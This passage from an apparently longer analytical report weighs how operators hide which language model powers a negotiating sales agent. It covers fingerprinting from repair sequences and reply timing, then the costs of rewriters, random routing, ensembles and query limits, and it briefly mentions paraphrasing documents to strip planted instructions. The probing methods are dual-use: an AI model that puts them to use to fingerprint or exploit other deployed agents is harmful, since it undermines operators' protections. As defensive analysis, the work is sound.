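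With six candidate models, one such string identified the right model 65% of the time, ten strings 93% and fifty 96%. The first result alone couldn't distinguish two sizes of Llama 3 or of Qwen 2.5, which share a tokenizer, but the sequence of repairs separated the Llama models 93% of the time and the Qwen models 97%. For example, the smaller Llama often got stuck repeating similar corrections. Identification worked even though every model except GPT-4o was told to claim to be GPT-4o. The six models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer formatting mistakes.

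The method needs access to failed attempts and a field that accepts arbitrary text, and the chair seller can withhold both. If the operator's software checks each message before sending it, the buyer sees only the valid ones. An offer doesn't need a free-text field if every field takes a number, a date or an item from a list.

The time an agent takes to reply is harder to conceal, because models differ in speed and in how long they reason. The random delays that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested didn't stop a retrained classifier. A fixed schedule should work better. If every reply is sent exactly two minutes after the buyer's message, the timing doesn't reveal how long the model took, as long as the model always finishes within those two minutes.

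Even after the operator has dealt with stray text, errors and delays, automated negotiators can learn a good deal from the offers themselves. Li, Murukannaiah and Jonker (2021), in *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies*, describe a neural network that recognises an opponent's strategy from its sequence of bids. One such strategy is to be tough at first and concede near the deadline. Their agent collects training data by negotiating with many different opponents over different kinds of deal.

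Neither study tests whether a bids-only format hides the language model. *AgentTrace* depends on a text field, and the 2021 method recognises strategies rather than base models. How often a buyer could identify the model from offers alone would depend on how differently the candidate models bargain under the seller's instructions.

The format also protects only the channel that uses it, so a help chatbot on the same model could still reveal the model. If the buyer learns from the bids that the seller always concedes in the last round before a deadline, it can wait for that round without identifying the model.

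## What each defense costs in quality, latency and money

A defense affects customers mainly by making answers slower or worse, and it raises the operator's bill. To compare the defenses, suppose the chair seller's agent writes a 300-token answer. Without a defense, the first token arrives after half a second and the rest follow at 100 tokens a second, so the customer sees text from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds after asking.

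The assumed speed is realistic. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 104 tokens a second without reasoning and 106–122 with it. But half a second is an optimistic wait for the first token of the answer. In November 2026, the firm's *LLM Leaderboard* listed waits of 0.44 seconds for the small Phi-4 Multimodal, 1.19 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.95 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 145 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reasons at length first. According to the firm's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, these averages include prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so a short message about chairs should get a faster reply.

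### The delay and price of a rewriter

A rewriting filter that waits for the whole draft can't start until 3.5 seconds. If the rewriter is as fast as the main model, the customer sees the first word at 4.0 seconds instead of 0.5 and the last at 7.0 instead of 3.5. The operator pays for 600 output tokens instead of 300.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Using it to rewrite a 300-token draft, with 200 tokens of instructions and 300 tokens of output, adds 0.4 cents per answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 would add 0.2 cents, since Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists it at half the price per token. Kurian and colleagues also suggest a smaller rewriter, since rewording a text needs less capability than writing it.

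An operator can pay for faster generation to recover the lost time. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* describes a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 output tokens a second. If output still takes half a second to start, a rewriter at that speed finishes at 4.4 seconds instead of 7.0. If the draft is also generated at that speed, the customer sees text start at 1.4 seconds and finish at 1.8, sooner than an answer with no defense would finish at standard speed. For GPT-6.2 Sol, this tier costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The delay also matters less with a model that reasons for half a minute before it answers, because few customers will notice another 3.5 seconds.

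Rewriting one sentence at a time can also shorten the wait. Suppose the answer has 12 sentences of 25 tokens each. The main model finishes the first sentence at 0.75 seconds, and the rewriter starts sending its version at 1.25 seconds. If the operator starts each rewriting call as soon as its sentence is ready, without waiting for the previous call to end, the full answer is complete at 4.25 seconds, only 0.75 seconds later than without a defense. If the calls ran one after another, the answer would take 9.75 seconds.

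But a rewriter that gets one sentence at a time can't tell what "it" refers to, and it may call the same thing an "order" in one sentence and a "purchase" in the next. The operator can include the draft's earlier sentences in each call, but not the later ones, which haven't been written yet. If the draft offers a price and then limits it to orders of 40 chairs, the rewriter has to reword the offer without the condition. It also can't merge or reorder sentences, so a classifier can still use the answer's arrangement to identify the model. With twelve calls, the operator also pays for the instructions twelve times. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, the rewriter adds 0.8 cents per answer, or 1.2 cents if each call includes the earlier sentences.

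Checking the rewritten text adds more delay. Kurian and colleagues propose regenerating any answer that differs too much from the original, and warn that this could be costly. If the check rejects a share $f$ of rewrites, independently each time, the average number of rewrites per answer is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If one attempt in five is rejected, an answer takes 1.25 attempts on average, but 4% of answers need at least three. Each failed attempt adds 3.5 seconds.

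These figures are calculations because no one seems to have measured how a rewriting filter affects task success, response time or price when an operator uses it to hide a model. Kurian and colleagues report cosine similarity but none of these three. Zhang and colleagues included the same kind of rewriting in their comparison of disguises and gave it no benchmark scores, reasoning that a model's usefulness doesn't change if nobody alters its weights. But the customer reads the rewritten text, so rewriting could still make the answers less useful.

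### Errors that rewriting introduces

Studies of paraphrasing for other purposes give some idea of how much it degrades text. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 paraphrased short test prompts, and annotators accepted between 33% and 92% of the results, depending on the model and the type of change requested. Many of the rejected paraphrases only ignored an instruction or sounded unnatural. Multiplying the rejection rates by the share of errors that concerned meaning suggests that between 0% and 21% of all paraphrases changed what the text said. Newer models may do better.

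Rewriting can also lose facts. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), language models rewrote medical case descriptions told in different voices. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts from one voice, but only 84% and 81% from two more distinctive ones. They also added details that such descriptions usually contain. Medical answers based on the rewrites were 2 percentage points less accurate for the distinctive voices, and the lost facts accounted for the difference. The models had shortened these descriptions by a third or more, so a filter that preserves length should lose fewer facts.

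Errors in numbers and legal terms are rarer in ordinary text but do more harm. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) gives examples from official European texts: three years became thirty, 15 million euros became 15 million dollars, and 1,700,000 jobs created in 1998 became 1,998,000 jobs created in 1700. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

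A rewriter can also make a statement sound more certain. In an example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a statement that people "perceived" that advertisements broke a rule became one that they "identified" violations. The distortion varied between models, and when a model rewrote the same text repeatedly, distorted statements rarely reverted. If the chair seller's agent writes that it should be able to deliver by 12 March and the rewriter turns this into a promise, the seller may be liable for a late delivery.

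*PARSE* (2026) covers a closely related defense, paraphrasing documents to remove instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. The paraphrase of one sentence from a company's annual filing dropped every figure, so an agent could no longer calculate growth from it. The paper proposes extracting the numbers and causal claims before rewriting, then checking that the paraphrase keeps them, which is similar to the comparison of prices and dates suggested earlier for the chair seller.

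Program code tolerates even less change, since renaming a variable in one place but not another breaks the program. Nobody seems to have published how often a rewriting filter makes this mistake. An operator can avoid the problem by leaving code untouched, but the code then keeps the main model's fingerprint.

The operator bears these costs whether or not the filter protects its model. In a stress test of LLMmap, *AttnDiff* (2026) measured how closely the fingerprints of several derived models matched those of their base models, before and after rewriting. For llemma_7b, similarity fell from 0.89 to between 0.72 and 0.74. For CodeLlama-7b, it started at 0.954 and fell no lower than 0.948. Operators should therefore test a filter on their own model before paying for it.

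### Quality under random routing

Random routing adds no extra calls. If model $i$ receives a share $w_i$ of the queries and succeeds on a share $q_i$ of them, average quality is

$$Q=\sum_i w_i q_i.$$

If an operator splits tasks equally between two models with success rates of 90% and 80%, the overall success rate is 85%, which is 5 percentage points lower than using the better model for every task.

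Protecting against rehearsal can require a larger loss in quality. In the earlier payoff example, the buyer gained from a tailored offer whenever one model handled more than 37.5% of the messages. If the best model succeeds on 90% of tasks and all the others on 80%, limiting the best model to that share lowers the average success rate from 90% to 83.75%. An operator with several equally good models that behave differently loses no quality on average, but such models may be hard to find.

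A random draw also gives up the savings from sending each query to a suitable model. *MixLLM* (2025) uses random routing as a baseline, and its own router achieved 97% of GPT-4's quality at 24% of the cost. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) suggests that such savings are less dependable. It compared routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets, and most performed about equally well. Several recent methods, including commercial routers, failed to reliably beat a simple baseline. Because the models have different strengths, a router that always chose the right one would do much better than existing routers or a random draw.

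The weighted average also assumes that a model does as well when continuing another model's conversation as it does in its own. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) with nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had one model write every answer in a conversation except the last, had a second model write the last, and compared the result with conversations that the second model had written alone.

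On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching models mid-conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. A quarter of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance. Weak models often did better after a strong model's answers. GPT-5 nano scored 13 points higher when it finished conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 8 points lower when it took over from GPT-5 nano. Switching within one model family can also affect quality. GPT-5 nano scored about 10 points higher on the instruction test when it took over from larger GPT-5 models, although switches between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on questions about a given passage.

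Khraishi and colleagues tested only a single switch at the end of a conversation. An operator that randomly picks one of three models for each message switches models on two of every three replies on average, and the effect of repeated switching is unknown.

The customer may also notice the switches, because one model might be brief and formal while the next opens with a compliment and adds a list. In the passage test, the second model sometimes stayed consistent with an earlier wrong answer instead of going back to the text. A sales agent could similarly repeat a mistaken delivery date from another model's message. It could also check stock that the previous model had already checked, or skip a step it wrongly believes is complete. An operator can reduce these problems by giving every model fixed instructions on tone and a record of offers and completed steps. Khraishi and colleagues suggest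 adding a short handoff instruction after a switch.

### What a change of model does to the cache

An agent resends the system prompt and the whole conversation to its model with every message. Vendors make this cheaper with prompt caching, which stores the results of processing a prompt so that the next request with exactly the same beginning can reuse them. A different model can't reuse those results and must process the whole prompt again. With GPT-6.2 Sol, processing a 10,000-token history costs 0.1 cents with the cache and 2 cents without it.

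In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web-research agents with 10,000-token system prompts on four models. With the best settings for each model, caching cut costs by 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 80% (GPT-5.2), so an agent that never reused a cached history would cost 1.7 to 4.9 times as much. Caching also cut the time to the first token by 6–31%. If the half-second wait in the example depends on a cached history, losing the cache would raise it to 0.53–0.72 seconds.

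Random routing keeps some of the savings from caching, because each model has its own cache and only has to process the text added since its last turn. Suppose a conversation has an 8,000-token system prompt and ten replies, and each exchange adds 400 tokens. Suppose also that every model charges GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, including $2.50 per million tokens for storing text in a 30-minute cache.

| Illustrative conversation of ten replies | Price |
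|---|---|
| One model with a cache | 6.8 cents |
| Three models taking turns, each with a cache | 12.1 cents |
| No cache at all | 22.8 cents |

Most of the cost increase from one model to three comes from processing the system prompt three times. On a busy service, other customers' conversations keep the system prompt in every model's cache, so the price falls to 4.9 cents with one model and 6.4 cents with three, an increase of about 30% instead of 78%. In a slow negotiation, switching may cost nothing extra, because the 30-minute cache will have expired if the buyer takes an hour to reply.

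### Merged ensembles

If three models each draft an answer and one of them then combines the drafts, the operator pays for four calls and 1,200 output tokens. At the prices above, and with the history in each model's cache, the ten-reply conversation costs about 26.6 cents, almost four times as much as with one model. Voting is slightly cheaper because a judge only has to name the best draft, but if all three models vote, the operator pays for six calls.

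The drafts can run at the same time, so three equally fast models take no longer than a rewriter, and text starts appearing at 4.0 seconds and finishes at 7.0. But the final model has to wait for the slowest draft. If one model writes at 50 tokens a second, its draft is ready at 6.5 seconds, and the customer sees text from 7.0 to 10.0. Using more drafts also makes a delay more likely. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of being late, at least one of three is late 27% of the time, and at least one of five 41% of the time. An operator can set a deadline and ignore late drafts, but then the slowest model rarely contributes, and the buyer can mostly leave that model out of its rehearsals.

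In Mixture-of-Agents, a well-known design of this type, several models draft answers, may revise them after reading one another's, and pass them to a final model. With $k$ models and $L$ rounds of drafting, it makes $kL+1$ calls. Three models and two rounds require seven calls, and the customer in the example would see the first word after 7.5 seconds.

The extra calls can improve the answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compares mixing different models with Self-MoA, which combines several drafts from the same model. Mixing can do better when the models are about equally good but have different strengths, such as mathematics and reasoning about code. If some of the models are weaker, the harm from their drafts can outweigh the benefit of variety. *LLMRouterBench* likewise reports limited gains from much larger sets of models. An operator that only wants better answers may therefore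 do as well by combining drafts from its best model, although this doesn't hide which model it is.

Blending the models' probabilities token by token avoids the wait for complete drafts, so text can start after about 0.5 seconds. But every model has to process every token, and the output is only as fast as the slowest model. As with rewriting, there seem to be no published measurements of how a merged ensemble affects quality, latency and operating cost when it is used to hide a model.

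### The defenses side by side

The other defenses are cheaper to run. With blocking, the operator loses every legitimate request that the filter refuses, which Gloaguen and colleagues consider a significant drawback if the filter has to cover a whole subject. Withholding log-probabilities takes confidence scores away from customers who use them. A query limit doesn't affect customers until they reach it, and then they have to wait for it to reset.

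The table uses the same example deployment. Delay is the extra time before the customer sees the first word. Price is the amount each defense adds to the cost of the ten-reply conversation, which is 6.8 cents without a defense.

| Defense | Added delay | Added price | Effect on quality | Counter-move left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking recognised probes | Little for a filter on questions, 3 s for a scan of complete answers | Little | Refuses some legitimate requests | Ask on-topic questions |
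| Rewriting the whole answer | 3.5 s | 4 cents | May lose facts or change terms | Retrain on rewritten answers |
| Rewriting by sentence | 0.75 s | 8–12 cents | Also loses context | Retrain, and use the order of sentences |
| Random routing per query | Up to about 0.2 s | 5.3 cents | Average of the models, with uneven tone | Find an offer that works on all of them, or keep trying |
| Merged ensemble | 3.5 s or more | 19.8 cents | Better or worse, depending on the models | Guess the combination and copy it |
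| Withholding log-probabilities | None | None | No confidence scores | Sample more answers |
| Query limits | None below the limit | Little | Turns away heavy users | Use several accounts, and rehearse on a copy |
| Offers in a fixed format | None | Saves money | No advice or explanation | Study the offers, or probe another service |

### Which combinations add protection

Withholding log-probabilities should accompany any defense that works on text. A rewriter achieves little if the interface also returns the main model's probabilities.

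A topic filter and a rewriter also complement each other. If a buyer asks for a random number and the model answers 42, a faithful rewriter must keep the 42. A topic filter can refuse that question, while the rewriter handles the on-topic questions that the filter lets through. Scanning the rewritten answers for model names adds less, because the rewriter is already instructed to remove them, but the scan is cheap and catches names the rewriter misses.

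Query limits strengthen random routing and add little to its quality loss, latency or expense. The combination doesn't help much if buyers can retry a failed offer within the limit.

Adding a rewriter to random routing is harder to justify. It makes each answer harder to attribute and gives all the models a similar tone, which customers may appreciate. But the main benefit of per-query routing is that the next model is unpredictable, and a rewriter doesn't add to that. It adds another 3.5 seconds and 4 cents, and risks the errors described above, for extra protection that no one has measured.

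A second rewriter is probably not worth adding. It delays the first word to 7.5 seconds, adds another risk of changing prices and conditions, and still has to keep the content that identifies the model. For the same reasons, there is little point in rewriting a merged ensemble's output when its final model has already reworded the drafts.

For a negotiating agent, the fixed template suggested earlier, in which an ordinary program sets the prices, is probably the best value because it costs almost nothing. If the agent must also converse, the operator can use a rewriter for the conversational text alone, and the 3.5 seconds it takes would fit within a fixed two-minute reply schedule.
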